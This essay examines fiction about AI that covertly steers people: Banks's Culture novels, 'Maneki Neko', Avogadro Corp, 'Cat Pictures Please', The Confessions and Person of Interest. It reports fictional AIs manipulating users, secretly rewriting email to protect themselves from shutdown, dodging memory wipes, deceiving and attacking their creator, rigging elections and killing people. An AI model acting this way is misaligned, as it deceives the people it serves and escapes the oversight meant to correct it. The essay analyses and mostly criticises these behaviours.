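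When Contact does intervene, it may offer advice or technology, or secretly back a party or a ruler. Wrong Questions' *A Political History of the Future* (2018) describes interventions ranging from gentle nudges towards fairer government to coups and civil wars. In *Matter* (2008), the Culture installs a servant named Holse as a political leader in his homeland. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, finds no pretence that Holse is especially wise or public-spirited, only a suggestion that he will do the job. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), Special Circumstances hires a mercenary, Cheradenine Zakalwe, to fight in other people's wars. In one of these wars, his employers turn out to want his side to lose.

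The Culture's most extreme intervention is open war with the Idirans, an expansionist religious empire. The conflict causes 851.4 billion casualties, a figure that *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) takes from *Consider Phlebas*.

Banks and his critics disagree about what decides between these methods. Jacobs thinks the main criterion is how close a civilisation already is to the Culture's values. The Culture mentors promising civilisations and may destroy implacably hostile ones. Banks's essay gives a gentler account, in which Contact helps other societies develop their own potential and takes care not to turn them into miniature Cultures. Heath, a philosopher, doubts this. He argues that Contact always backs the side that shares its values, including the belief that machines deserve full rights, and so reproduces the Culture whatever its members intend. A politician in *Use of Weapons*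 makes the same complaint and adds that the Culture seems to want machines to run every civilisation.

If Banks's account is right, Contact should sometimes be pleased with a society that has grown quite unlike the Culture. The novels offer little evidence either way, because they mostly follow operations against empires and caste systems, which Contact would oppose even if his account were wrong.

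### The defence from statistics

Banks built a justification into the series from the beginning. In an interview that Roberts (2014) published, Banks said that the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing when it interfered without permission. However, in *Use of Weapons*, Sma, who works for Special Circumstances, tells Zakalwe that her colleagues think they can prove they are right but can never be sure.

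The novels never show the figures, which would have to cover every intervention, including those that Special Circumstances abandoned or would prefer to forget. They would also need comparisons with similar planets that Contact left alone, which is why its decision about Earth matters. The comparisons would still be misleading if Contact intervened mainly where it expected success, since those planets would probably have done better anyway. To avoid this bias, Contact would have to pick some planets at random and let them suffer when it could have helped.

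Someone also has to define "good". If becoming more like the Culture counts as an improvement, the record will almost automatically make intervention look good, which is another form of Heath's objection.

The size of the failures matters as much as their number. If a successful intervention saved ten million lives (an invented figure) and a disastrous one killed 4.5 billion people, the approximate toll of the civil war in *Look to Windward* (2000), Special Circumstances could succeed 99 times in 100 and still do great harm, because the 99 successes would save fewer than a billion people. To save more people than it killed, it would have to keep disasters rarer than about one in 450. It would need roughly 1,350 interventions in a row without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that disasters were that rare, assuming the cases are alike and independent.

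A good enough record could therefore justify a general policy of intervening. To justify a particular intervention, Contact would also have to show that the society resembled those in the record, and it would know least about this when the society was unusual. Benefits to other planets would do little to justify the intervention to the people it harmed, and their consent is a separate problem.

### *The Player of Games*

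The most successful operation in the novels works through a man who does not know he is part of it. Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, has grown bored. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone supposedly rejected by Special Circumstances for its bad character, tempts him into cheating in a match against a gifted girl and then blackmails him. To escape the blackmail, he accepts Contact's invitation to visit the distant Empire of Azad. The empire is named after a game so complex that results in it determine people's posts, and the overall winner becomes emperor. Contact lets Gurgeh think he will compete as a guest and soon lose.

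Gurgeh keeps winning, with help he only partly recognises. When he is close to losing one match, the drone Flere-Imsaho shows him the empire's secret broadcasts of sex and torture, and he goes back and wins. The drone also monitors which language he speaks, because its superiors have warned it that Culture people begin to think differently when they stop speaking Marain, a language that Minds designed. Jacobs points out that Gurgeh discovers his best style, in which he arranges his pieces like the Culture itself, with no central authority, only after speaking Marain again for some time.

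The emperor, Nicosar, loses the final game, starts a massacre and dies when his own shot rebounds from the drone's shield. The empire then collapses. Flere-Imsaho tells Gurgeh afterwards that Special Circumstances had used him to bring it down. The reader learns in the book's last lines that Flere-Imsaho was also Mawhrin-Skel. The blackmail that got Gurgeh to leave home was therefore part of the operation, and the novel gives no sign that he ever finds out.

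The Azadians see only a foreign visitor playing a game they invited him to play, so the Culture can easily deny its part until the end. Such a small intervention can bring down the empire only because Azad depends on one contest more heavily than most societies do. Heath describes the game as literally holding the empire's institutions together, and once a foreigner has won it, the emperor has no other claim to rule. Jacobs notes that the Minds seem to know from the start that they do not fully understand Azad's politics, in which case some of their success was luck.

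### *Inversions*

*Inversions* (1998) is set on a planet of kings and crossbows where nobody has heard of the Culture, and no drone explains the events afterwards. The book alternates between two stories. In one, a foreign woman named Vosill is physician to the king of Haspidus, and her assistant Oelph secretly reports on her. In the other, a man named DeWar guards UrLeyn, the ruler of another country.

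Readers have to work out from clues who these two are. Vosill knows too much medicine, and people who threaten her tend to die in unexplained ways. When her enemies tie her up for torture, Oelph shuts his eyes, hears a commotion and opens them to find the torturers dead. She carries a battered old dagger, which readers of the other novels may suspect is a disguised machine. She later excuses herself from dinner on a ship because of "special circumstances" and vanishes. DeWar tells a child stories about a land of plenty where two friends quarrel over whether to interfere with poorer peoples for their own good.

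Vosill and DeWar are probably the two friends. In *Travelling Theory in a Parallel Universe*, Mina reads them as opposites, with the doctor intervening and the bodyguard holding back. But the evidence is thin enough that Jacobs lists the novel only as possibly part of the series. No Mind appears in it, so readers must infer first that Vosill works for Special Circumstances and then that machines are behind her mission.

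The two stories look like a small experiment. Vosill influences her king towards reform, and his kingdom, Haspidus, prospers. UrLeyn's country does not, and Perrund, the woman DeWar loves, kills him. But Perrund has been working for Haspidus, so the country with the Culture's agent helped to ruin the country without one. This makes the comparison unreliable, and Contact's statistics would have the same flaw because real neighbouring countries also affect each other.

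### *Look to Windward*

In *Look to Windward* the Culture tries to end the caste system of the Chelgrians, a species descended from predators. The Culture Wiki's *Caste War*, a fan-written history with chapter references, reconstructs the events. The Culture secretly supports an egalitarian movement and wins it votes in parliament by promising technology. The movement's candidate becomes president and removes the legal restrictions on the lower castes. His successor, Muonze, comes from one of those castes. After some guards revolt unsuccessfully against the reforms, the government gives the lower castes more weapons and more authority in the armed forces.

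The Culture expects no further trouble and begins to withdraw. Muonze then calls on the newly armed castes to attack the upper castes. Ninety per cent of the Culture's contacts are soon dead, in hiding or held hostage. The war kills about 4.5 billion Chelgrians in under fifty days, according to the wiki, which cites the novel's fourteenth chapter. Reviews, including Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), often round this up to five billion. Banks once spoke loosely of millions.

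The war stops after the Culture confesses to both sides what it has done. The original plan had depended on secrecy, but the confession seems to have given both sides someone else to blame. By Chelgrian custom, the war dead cannot enter heaven until an equal number of enemies has died, so a bereaved soldier named Quilan travels to one of the Culture's artificial worlds on a secret mission to kill that many of its people.

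Banks explained the failure himself in *LOOK TO WINDWARD was published in 2000*, a web page about the novel. Once Special Circumstances is almost certain that it can change a society, he said, the art lies in doing so with minimal resources, and here it tried to "finesse it too much". Asimov's minimum necessary change has become a matter of professional pride. Jacobs instead attributes the failure to the Minds' being good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs but much worse at predicting anyone else. The two explanations are compatible, since a larger presence on the planet might have given the Minds time to correct a bad forecast.

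Roberts asked Banks whether the war showed that the statistical approach was flawed. Banks thought not. He replied that nobody gets everything right, and that the disaster is added to the statistics and makes later interventions more cautious. This is a reasonable defence of continuing to keep a record, but it also means the record understated the danger when Special Circumstances used it to approve the Chelgrian plan.

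### Steering at home

The Culture's citizens appear to govern themselves. Anyone may call a referendum, and everyone affected by the result may vote. According to Banks's essay, ships and habitats voted separately before the Idiran war on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. A split that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Minds control what people think. But Banks also says that machines usually carry out the decisions, and that on a starship even the most arrogant Mind will at least pretend to listen.

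In *Excession* (1996), a few Minds try to start a war without asking anyone. They want to stop the Affront, a jovial species that is very cruel to its victims, but the Culture as a whole does not want to fight. When a mysterious and immensely powerful object appears in space, the conspirators use the crisis to let the Affront seize a store of old Culture warships. The Affront then starts a war it cannot win. The conspirators reason much as Asimov's robots do under the Zeroth Law, accepting harm now for a greater good later, though nothing in their design compels them to.

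Other Minds uncover the plot, so in this case superintelligent machines act as a check on one another. Hardly any human citizens know about it, so they can't play that role. The novel also shows steering on a personal scale. Special Circumstances gives the diplomat Byr Genar-Hofoen a false reason to board the ship *Sleeper Service*, which wants to reunite him with a former lover and will help only if he comes.

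*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a blog essay, argues that such control is normal. It deliberately reads the books against their apparent intention and refuses to explain anything by the needs of the plot. On this reading, the citizens are suspiciously alike for a population of trillions, probably because the Minds alter their genes to keep them that way. The essay cites the birth rate as further evidence. In a society without scarcity, anyone who wanted an army of cloned and indoctrinated children could raise one, and after thousands of years such people should by now outnumber everyone else. They don't, so the essay concludes that something must be stopping them. It also calls Special Circumstances a sham, because Minds could build artificial agents that would outperform any human.

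The argument about birth rates is the best of these. Banks mentions only a convention that each person has one child, and it is hard to see how a convention alone could hold for so long. He also partly confirms the genetic claim. In an interview that Jacobs quotes, he says that people in the Culture altered their inheritance to make themselves fairly sane and rational. But he presents this as something they chose and know about, so it would not be secret. *The Player of Games* is evidence against the charge that human agents are pointless, because Nicosar could have dismissed a defeat by a machine much more easily than a defeat by a man. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay makes a similar point, calling Gurgeh a human "front" that the Minds need for psychological effect, although the commenter also thinks the Culture's humans are essentially well-loved pets.

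### Yudkowsky's objection and Banks's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, objects to the Minds even if they never deceive anybody. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he says they take over the role of main character, and compares them to Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's *Narnia* books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He asks readers whether they would still want the Minds if they could have the Culture's health, wealth and long lives without them. He would prefer people to gradually become more intelligent themselves and then decide what kind of galaxy to make.

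He does not think Contact's good works solve the problem. A Mind could do the work better and faster, so the humans involved are only filling a role that someone has given them. And if relieving suffering is all that justifies people's lives in the Culture, their lives will lose that justification when the suffering ends. Gurgeh is a good example for this argument, because someone else planned the great achievement of his life.

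Yudkowsky's argument is weakest in the choice it offers. Defenders of the Culture can answer that its wealth and safety depend on the Minds, and that humans alone would have lost to the Idirans. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and says that it makes the Minds a necessary evil, which people accept to get the Culture's other benefits. Many readers would happily accept the Minds on those terms. Still, his argument shows that proof of good results could not settle the matter, because people also want to bring about the results themselves.

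Banks had little doubt that the Culture was good. He told Publishers Weekly, in *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012), that he invented it because he wanted Zakalwe, a ruthless and damaged man, to work for the "demonstrably good guys". He called the Culture his secular heaven and told Roberts that he probably endorsed its point of view too much. Kross (2017) defends him on similar lines in *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels*. She accepts that the Culture is flawed and employs others to do its dirty work, but she values the books for imagining people who cooperate instead of getting ahead at one another's expense.

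Banks made the machines in these novels mostly kind, but his decision as author cannot settle whether kindness gives them the right to interfere. He compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking bread and sweetmeats to the village poor. He thought this better than nothing, and noted that the Culture, unlike the lady, had done nothing to cause the trouble it was trying to relieve. Roberts replied with the example of the Chelgrians.

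## Stories of machines that act through email, search and apps

Asimov's Machines run a planned world economy and Banks's Minds have starships, so both writers had to invent a society in which machines could reach everybody. By the late 1990s, many readers already got their mail and news through other people's computers, so a writer could leave out most of that invention and just imagine that one of those computers had its own plans.

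This made the stories smaller in scale. Their machines find somebody a job or a cup of coffee, whereas Asimov's Machines ruin industrialists and Special Circumstances brings down empires. The change also affected what a machine could plausibly know. Psychohistory works on whole populations and fails with individuals, and Asimov's Machines can't grade cotton. A search engine has a great deal of information about each person who uses it, including things they have told nobody else, but perhaps very little about where their society is heading.

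### The favours in "Maneki Neko"

In Bruce Sterling's 1998 short story "Maneki Neko", reprinted in *Lightspeed*, Tsuyoshi Shimizu restores old videotapes at home in Tokyo. He belongs to a network whose members do favours for strangers. AI programs on the network keep a record of every good deed, and requests for new ones arrive through a pocket computer called a pokkecon. Strangers send pickles and baby clothes to his pregnant wife, Ai. One day, while he is buying a coffee, he gets instructions on the pokkecon to buy another to take away, and then to give it to an unshaven man on a bench outside. The coffee is the man's favourite kind. Tsuyoshi makes the members' sign, a hand curled like a cat's paw, but the man doesn't recognise it and seems never to have heard of the network that helped him.

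Later that day the errands become stranger. They involve a bottle of bay rum aftershave and a maneki neko, the ceramic cat with a raised paw that Japanese people keep for luck.

| Who | What they do | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign woman in a shoe shop | Gives Ai a boxed china cat for someone at the Hotel Daruma | Puts the cat in a member's hands |
| Ai | Sends Tsuyoshi to deliver it and get a haircut there | Puts him in the hotel barber shop |
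| Tsuyoshi | Buys bay rum and hands it to Zimmerman, a very tall tourist | Equips a man who can reach the ventilation |
| Zimmerman | Pours it through a high grate on the fourth floor | Disables Mitch, a bodyguard who is violently allergic to it |
| Tsuyoshi | Slips the boxed cat into a flight bag on a luggage cart | Tells Mitch's client that the network has found her |

Nobody in the chain appears to know what it is for. Tsuyoshi does not ask why a stranger needs aftershave, and Zimmerman reads his instructions off a screen and goes to his room. When Mitch's client accuses Tsuyoshi of poisoning her bodyguard, he says, truthfully as far as he knows, that he never did, and adds that he doubts it is illegal anyway. The network has divided the act among people who can each honestly deny meaning any harm, whereas in "The Evitable Conflict" one Machine has both the intention and the means.

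The plan also works despite some mistakes. The network expects Ai to make the delivery, so while Tsuyoshi is in the barber's chair, it tells him to go to the ladies' room. When he explains who he is, it answers "Recalibrating" and gives him the aftershave errand instead. Sterling's network asks for one small thing at a time and can change the next request, whereas Special Circumstances was already withdrawing when its plan for the Chelgrians went wrong.

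### What Louise sees

Mitch's client is Louise Hashimoto, a federal prosecutor from Providence, Rhode Island. She once arrested a software pirate and seized his server, which held AI search engines. China cats began to appear around her the same day. Since then her letters have gone missing, her toilets don't flush, and car alarms go off as she walks past. Old women with walking frames get in front of her when she is in a hurry. People send her free pizzas, but never the kind she likes. The man on the bench got exactly the coffee he wanted, so the network evidently uses its knowledge of people's tastes to torment her as well as to comfort strangers.

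She complains that she couldn't prove any of it in court, and she is right, because a disliked pizza is not evidence of anything and the incidents are suspicious only when taken together. But someone who has begun to keep count will also count things that would have happened anyway, such as children spitting on pavements, which they did before Louise raided a server. Some of her list may be ordinary bad luck, and neither she nor the reader can tell which part.

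Spicer's *The AI Computer as Therapist* is a psychoanalytic reading of this story and one by Naomi Kritzer. It cites the analyst Jacques Lacan's remark that a husband's jealousy may be pathological even if his wife really is unfaithful. Spicer leaves open whether Louise is paranoid. He is more troubled by the contented members, who never wonder about the machines' motives, and he compares them to a swarm of insects. The comparison is slightly unfair to Tsuyoshi, who phones his wife to say that things are getting odd at the hotel. But he goes on helping, and his good nature makes him useful to the machines.

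The network begins to act openly after Tsuyoshi presses the distress button on his pokkecon and Mitch, on Louise's orders, ties him to the bed. A white cat appears on the hotel room's screen and orders Louise to let him go. The power fails, the shower turns itself on, and crowds on bicycles and skateboards converge on the hotel. Then Tsuyoshi's brother arrives at the window on a cleaners' platform. In the opening scene, he was a drunk, overworked manager who wanted to escape to a monastery without computers but didn't dare go alone. He tells Louise that they have everything in common and offers to take her to the monastery, and she goes.

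Years earlier a pokkecon had introduced Tsuyoshi to his future wife by telling him to talk to her about Felix the Cat. The escape may be another piece of matchmaking. If so, the network has got rid of a prosecutor and helped a member's unhappy brother at the same time, while both of them think they are running away from it. Sterling never confirms this. In *Author Spotlight*, a Lightspeed interview about the story, he called it speculation about how such a life might look and feel, not a moral sermon. He added that people who fear powerful networks are projecting their own anxieties. That is an odd comment on this story, because the network really is after Louise.

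### *Avogadro Corp*: a program that rewrites requests

The machine in William Hertling's novel acts only through email. David Ryan is a senior developer at Avogadro, an internet search company with its own email service, where he is building ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project. ELOPe suggests changes that will make a message more persuasive to its recipient, based on an analysis of which messages have worked on that person before. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, in the company's pilot test the rewritten messages persuade even project members who know that ELOPe has altered them.

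But ELOPe uses so much computing power that it threatens the email service, and the head of the division tells the team to reduce the load or leave his servers. Ryan can't make the program faster in time, so he decides to use ELOPe, which is built to persuade, to get managers to give him more machines. In one night, he lets it read and secretly alter all the company's internal email, with the goal of defending and advancing the ELOPe project.

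The project soon receives 5,000 servers from other divisions. In Hertling's own summary of *Avogadro Corp*, the team is delighted at first, then frightened when its members realise that the program is redirecting company money, moving staff around and manipulating them too. People who look into the project too closely lose access to their accounts or end up chasing false leads. Someone orders major upgrades to the company's floating data centres for no obvious reason.

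All this works because a large company runs on written requests. A manager who gets a reasonable message from a colleague acts on it, and the colleague, who did send a message, has no reason to check how it read on arrival. Asimov's Machines have authority of their own, since people follow their figures. ELOPe has none and borrows everybody else's. (How far real writing aids change what people think is a matter for experiments.)

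The plot doesn't need ELOPe to become wicked, or even conscious. Ryan gave it a goal with no limit and no exception for himself. A program instructed to protect a project will treat an auditor as an obstacle, and the developer who wants to switch it off as a bigger one. Ryan is the first person at Avogadro to steer his colleagues in secret, which he does to meet a deadline, and ELOPe then continues the practice.

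Gene Keyes, an employee who distrusts computers and keeps heaps of printouts, uncovers the pattern. During the company's two-week holiday shutdown, he sits in the empty building, finds a series of discrepancies and collects the evidence for senior management. He trusts paper because "paper doesn't change". A program that controls the mail can alter what people read about the past as well as what they do next, so an investigator needs records the program cannot alter. Byerley had no such records and had to ask the Machines about their own errors.

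### Three people in "Cat Pictures Please"

The AI in Naomi Kritzer's 2015 story works inside a search engine built by a large company in Mountain View, California. Nobody knows it is conscious. It wants pictures of cats, which people post all the time, and wants to do some good in return. It explains that a search engine can work out what people are asking for without being conscious, but has to be conscious to give them what they actually need.

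The AI first looks for guidance in moral codes. Most of the Ten Commandments don't apply to it. For example, it wants pictures of people's cats but doesn't covet the cats themselves. The Buddhist Eightfold Path and Asimov's laws are no more helpful. Spicer's explanation is that these codes were all written for beings with bodies. Asimov's First Law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, which a search engine that can see into millions of lives would do constantly, though the AI doesn't discuss this.

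The AI in Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please" finds that machines like itself are mostly evil in science fiction. Its favourite exception is Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko", which it likes because the people in it do what the AI tells them. It seems to overlook Louise, the prosecutor whom the network in Sterling's story harasses.

It then chooses some people to help, all of them cat owners.

Stacy hates her job, has a flatmate who never washes up and is probably depressed. The AI wants her to see a therapist and find better work, so it changes what she sees online. She eventually does both and loves the new job, and the AI counts her as a success.

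Bob is the pastor of a very conservative church. He preaches against same-sex marriage, watches gay pornography and reads personal advertisements from men looking for men. The AI has read the research and concluded that gay men stay gay and are much happier when they are open about it, so it tries to force Bob into the open by steering him towards advertisers who might recognise him. For a long time it sees no result.

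Bethany also seems depressed, and her boyfriend treats her badly. The AI wants her to get help, but she doesn't. She falls behind on her bills, asks for money online and spends what strangers give her on expensive shoes that hurt her feet. The AI is baffled by her and decides to stop interfering and give people only what they ask for.

Then the AI notices Bob's cat in a photograph, in front of unfamiliar furniture. Bob had slept with a man who recognised him. The man kept his secret but persuaded him to tell his wife. Bob now lives in Iowa, works at a liberal Methodist church and has a boyfriend. The AI counts two successes in three cases, admits that the sample is hopelessly unscientific, and concludes that it needs to do more research. It sets up a dating site and asks for payment in cat pictures.

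The AI is right to be modest about its sample, but it overlooks a bigger problem, which is that it has nobody to compare Stacy with. She might have changed jobs without its help. Bob's case is more worrying because the AI counted on someone recognising him but had no control over what that person would do. A less kind stranger could have ended Bob's career and broken up his family in public, even though the AI had only influenced which advertisements he saw.

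Spicer thinks the AI resembles a bad therapist who is sure in advance what is good for the patient. Following Lacan, he holds that people are attached to their own unhappiness and that an adviser who simply removes it has misunderstood them. The story can be explained with less theory. Bethany may have wanted the shoes more than she minded the bills, and the AI knows what she bought but not what the shoes meant to her.

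### People who know about the app

In *Better Living Through Algorithms* (Kritzer, 2023), people know that they are being guided, unlike those in "Cat Pictures Please". Linnea, an office worker, joins an app called Abelique because her boss, Keith, insists. It tells her when to get up, what to cook and what to wear. Other users ring her with reminders, and after two weeks she has to ring people too. She had once wanted to draw, so the app has her draw a dragon and sends her to a forum of amateur artists. She follows the instructions willingly and can stop whenever she likes.

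Even so, the app hides who runs it from its users, and it hides more from their managers, who recommend it to staff as an aid to health and productivity. When Linnea fills in the questionnaire to please Keith, the app wipes her answers, tells her to say what she wants for herself, and offers her a report to forward to him that will make her look obedient. Later it tells her when he will be out, so she can take a long lunch. It encourages some users to leave their jobs and pays their bills out of a common fund. By the definition used here, the employers are the ones it secretly steers, until they catch on and tell everyone to delete it.

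Linnea's friend Margo, a journalist, discovers that a university laboratory built the AI behind the app, gave it the goal of making people happier and watched what happened. A former member tells her that the laboratory only compared one good thing with another. Still, the users had not known they were in an experiment.

Unlike Asimov's psychohistory, which fails if people learn the forecast, most of Abelique's advice still works when people know the theory, because early nights and walks in the park do them good anyway. Linnea does feel that some of the magic has gone. Outsiders do more damage, because they now see how the system works and use it to sell diet shakes and pyramid schemes. One morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement, and she stops answering the calls and leaves her pencils unused.

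Months later Kristin, another of the artists, invites Linnea out to paint. Linnea first asks whether the app put her up to it. Kristin says no, and there is no reason to doubt her, but they met because the app had sent them to the same park. At a fountain they find four other people sketching, and Linnea gives a sheet of paper and a brush to an older woman with crayons, much as a stranger once gave her a box of watercolours. In *Clarkesworld #200, May 2023*, a review of the magazine issue that carried the story, Silverwolf concludes that the program changes society even as people stop using it. That is a broad conclusion to draw from half a dozen people at a fountain, but the change does seem to be their own, unlike Vrasayana's new career.

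### When the machine tells the story

In "The Evitable Conflict" the reader sees the damage first and Calvin has to infer the motive from it, whereas "Cat Pictures Please" gives the motive first. The AI says it doesn't want to be evil and jokes about cats, so most readers like it well before it starts interfering in Bob's life. Steffen, in *Hugo Short Story Review*, found the AI likeable and easy to root for, though he also thought it scary that a search engine has such power over what people see.

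Only the AI speaks in Kritzer's story. If Bob, a married pastor, noticed that the personal ads kept offering him men who might know him, he could reasonably think that someone was setting a trap. His account would sound like Louise's. Sterling lets the reader hear both sides. He follows Tsuyoshi as he runs his errands in good faith, then shuts him in a room with Louise, whom the errands have frightened.

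The AI narrator also chooses what evidence the reader sees. Admitting its failure with Bethany makes it more believable, but the reader can't know whether it had other failures. It also addresses the reader as one of its users, boasting that it knows where "you" live and shop and what frightens you, and it ends by inviting you to join its dating site. Since it usually helps people by showing them a useful advertisement, the whole confession may be an advertisement too.

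*Avogadro Corp* gives readers more independent evidence. Mal Warwick on Books' review, *cautionary tale about artificial intelligence*, describes an omniscient narrator who enters the thoughts of a large cast but stays mostly with Ryan. Readers can compare what several people believe about the same odd message, and they judge ELOPe mainly by its effects. They may never work out what its inner life is like, and Fourmilab's reviewer can't say whether it is conscious.

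In Paul Bradley Carr's novel *The Confessions*, published in July 2025, a machine confesses to the people it has harmed. According to the Publishers Weekly review, *The Confessions* (2025), millions of people let an AI called LLIAM decide everything from where to have dinner to whom to marry. Sheridan (2025), in *Book Review / The Confessions by Paul Bradley Carr*, quotes a passage in which an executive makes the product a success by having it give one answer, without sources or reasons. LLIAM's users know they are taking advice, so this is not hidden steering in the strict sense. But they have nothing to judge the advice by, which leaves them hardly better able to judge it than Ivan, the engineer who ended up approving whatever Claude proposed.

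LLIAM then becomes conscious, looks back over every question it has answered and finds that it has been an accomplice to murder, fraud and child abuse. It feels guilty and disappears. The country nearly comes to a standstill because people no longer know how to make decisions. Then letters of apology begin to arrive, revealing what husbands, colleagues and friends have done, and people turn on one another. Maud Brookes, the former nun who taught LLIAM ethics, learns from one letter about the worst crime of the company's chief executive.

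An outside narrator reports LLIAM's guilt, while Kritzer's AI describes its own good intentions, so the reader has more reason to believe in the guilt. But sincere remorse doesn't make LLIAM careful. It exposes secrets because it believes this is right, as Kritzer's AI tried to do with Bob, but in LLIAM's case no discreet stranger softens the result.

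## Person of Interest and other television: rival machines and the turn to open force

Apart from Banks's Minds, the machines described so far have no rivals. The American CBS series *Person of Interest* puts two steering machines in one city and has them fight over it. They watch through much the same cameras and phones, so they differ mostly in how they use what they see.

Person of Interest starts as a crime drama. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, hires John Reese, a former CIA agent, and in most early episodes the two try to save a stranger. Finch knows whom to save because he built the Machine, a surveillance AI that predicts killings.

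### A machine that gives out only a number

Finch built the Machine for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find terrorists before they struck. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government calls "irrelevant" and ignores. For each case, it gives out a person's Social Security number but does not reveal whether that person will kill or be killed.

The restriction protects citizens from officials. A government that could read everything the Machine knew could use it to ruin political opponents, which would be much harder with only a number. Jonathan Nolan, the series' creator, gave this reason in the Smithsonian magazine interview *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*. He compared the Machine to Gmail, whose users accepted that a computer read their emails because the company promised that no human would. He also admitted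 that the missing information made good drama.

But officials cannot check evidence they cannot see. A number is a very small intervention, but its effect depends on who receives it. In "Relevance" (season 2, episode 16), the government agent Sameen Shaw kills suspected terrorists on information from a source she knows only as "Research". When her partner starts asking where the information comes from, their employers try to kill them both.

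Finch restrained the Machine itself more harshly. Earlier versions had lied to him, and one tried to kill him through the building's ventilation. TV Tropes' episode guide *Prophets* quotes him as saying that only one version in 43 did not try to trick or kill him. He made that one delete its memories every night. In "Zero Day" (2.21) he discovers that it has got round this by inventing a businessman called Thornhill, whose employees print out its memories and type them back in. Like the people running errands in "Maneki Neko", they do an ordinary job for an employer they have never met.

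The Machine also acts in other ways. It once arranged for Finch to meet the woman he fell in love with. At the end of the first season, a hacker and contract killer known as Root kidnaps Finch. Reese looks into a street camera and asks the Machine for help, and a payphone rings. In "God Mode" (2.22) the Machine guides both Reese and Root directly, and it later makes Root its "analog interface", the person who tells others what it wants.

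Root worships the Machine and despises people, which makes her an alarming choice to work for it. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, an essay on the whole series, argues that the Machine chose her partly to reform her. It keeps her in a mental hospital while they argue over whether human lives matter. If the essay is right, the Machine steers its own staff as well, though Root knows that it is steering her.

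### How Samaritan gets in

A former colleague of Finch's designed the second machine, Samaritan. Decima Technologies, a private company run by John Greer, a disillusioned British spy, obtains it. Samaritan needs the government's surveillance feeds, and Greer gets them by secretly steering events himself.

In the third season, a militant group called Vigilance fights government spying and exposes the programme that runs the Machine, which the government then shuts down. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, an official warns that the president will not risk another surveillance scandal. Vigilance then kidnaps several of the people responsible for the programme and puts them on trial. After a bomb goes off, the frightened government gives Samaritan access to its surveillance feeds. Vigilance's members sincerely opposed surveillance, but they helped to bring in a more dangerous form of it.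 Finch learns only afterwards that Decima created the group for this purpose.

Greer does not plan to control Samaritan himself. He wants it to take over from human governments, which he thinks have failed.

Samaritan's early work in the fourth season is mostly quiet. In "Nautilus" (4.02), Claire Mahoney, a gifted young mathematician whose parents have died, follows an online treasure hunt around New York. The man who puts out the clues does it for money and does not know who pays him. The hunt has led Claire to steal files from Silverpool, a private military company. Samaritan leaks them to the press, and the resulting war-crimes investigation ends Silverpool's work on a threat-detection system that might have become a competitor. The reporters' story is true, and they have no reason to suspect that a machine wanted it published. Claire learns that the hunt was a recruitment test but joins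 anyway, because Samaritan offers her a world in which things happen for a reason.

In "Prophets" (4.05), Simon Lee, a pollster who has never been wrong, predicts that the governor of New York will win re-election by 52 to 48, but the governor loses by the same margin. Lee notices that votes have vanished and that an unusual number of his campaign's calls to voters met a busy signal. His colleagues assume he made a mistake. The winner, Michelle Perez, then collapses at a public ceremony and dies, and her deputy becomes governor, as Samaritan had wanted. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever* recounts Greer's claim that Samaritan has placed 58 such candidates around the country, chosen for their lack of backbone.

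Finch's team saves Lee by methods much like Samaritan's. They guide him around the city without his knowledge, keeping him away from cameras. Finch then destroys the evidence and persuades Lee that his polling was wrong, so that Samaritan will no longer consider him a threat. Lee survives with his reputation damaged, believing he had some kind of breakdown. The people who know the election was rigged keep it secret because they have decided that this is safer for him.

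In "M.I.A." (4.13), Samaritan runs the whole town of Maple, New York. It controls the main employer and emails the mayor orders backed by death threats. Finch works out that it is using Maple as an ant farm, making the residents happy and then disturbing their lives to see how they react. People who ask questions tend to lose their jobs. The company's factory hides experiments with brain implants. Once Reese and Root expose the experiments, Samaritan abandons the town, whose economy depends on it.

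### Why Samaritan turns to force

Samaritan kills people from the start. Unseen gunmen shoot the soldiers who corner Claire in "Nautilus", and an assassin kills Perez in "Prophets". Samaritan later changes how much it disguises its violence, and from whom.

The clearest turning point is "The Cold War" (4.10). Samaritan wants to destroy the Machine but cannot find it, so it starts handling "irrelevant" cases itself to draw the Machine out. One of its agents talks an abused woman out of killing her husband and then poisons him. When the Machine stays silent, Samaritan lets crime and traffic get out of control. The two AIs then talk, with Root speaking for the Machine and a small boy for Samaritan. Samaritan says it will destroy the Machine, and then sets off a stock market crash.

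Only the Machine and its helpers recognise this as a show of force by Samaritan. Other New Yorkers see a crime wave and falling share prices, both of which have familiar explanations. Finch's team knows what to look for and no longer accepts apparent accidents as accidents, so Samaritan gains little by being subtle with them and sends people with guns.

The season finale, "YHWH" (4.22), complicates this. The official in charge of the programme, known only as Control, hears that Samaritan is planning something called the Correction. She discovers that agents have been told to stay out of a house in Washington, in a memo that carries her name but that she never wrote. Bomb-making materials in the house convince her that Samaritan will attack the Supreme Court, but her men find no bomb at the court. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH*, Greer tells her that a massacre would have drawn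 attention to Samaritan, and that real control is surgical, invisible and used only when necessary.

The supposed plot was a test of loyalty. Control's investigation has shown Samaritan which agents would resist, and Samaritan's operatives kill them. A sniper also shoots two rival gang leaders whom Samaritan considers disruptive, though one survives. Greer's principle limits only how many people Samaritan kills at a time, not the total. In the fifth season, detective Lionel Fusco traces a series of disappearances to a tunnel full of bodies.

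By then neither side can win the war by nudging people. Finch releases a computer virus that destroys both machines, and Reese dies making sure that no copy of Samaritan survives, though a copy of the Machine does. The force in this series is open in the sense that its targets recognise it, but the public has lived through a rigged election and a market crash without learning that a machine was responsible for either.

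### Where the two machines differ

| | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | Its agents, but not the people it watches | Almost nobody, since refusal makes a person a threat |
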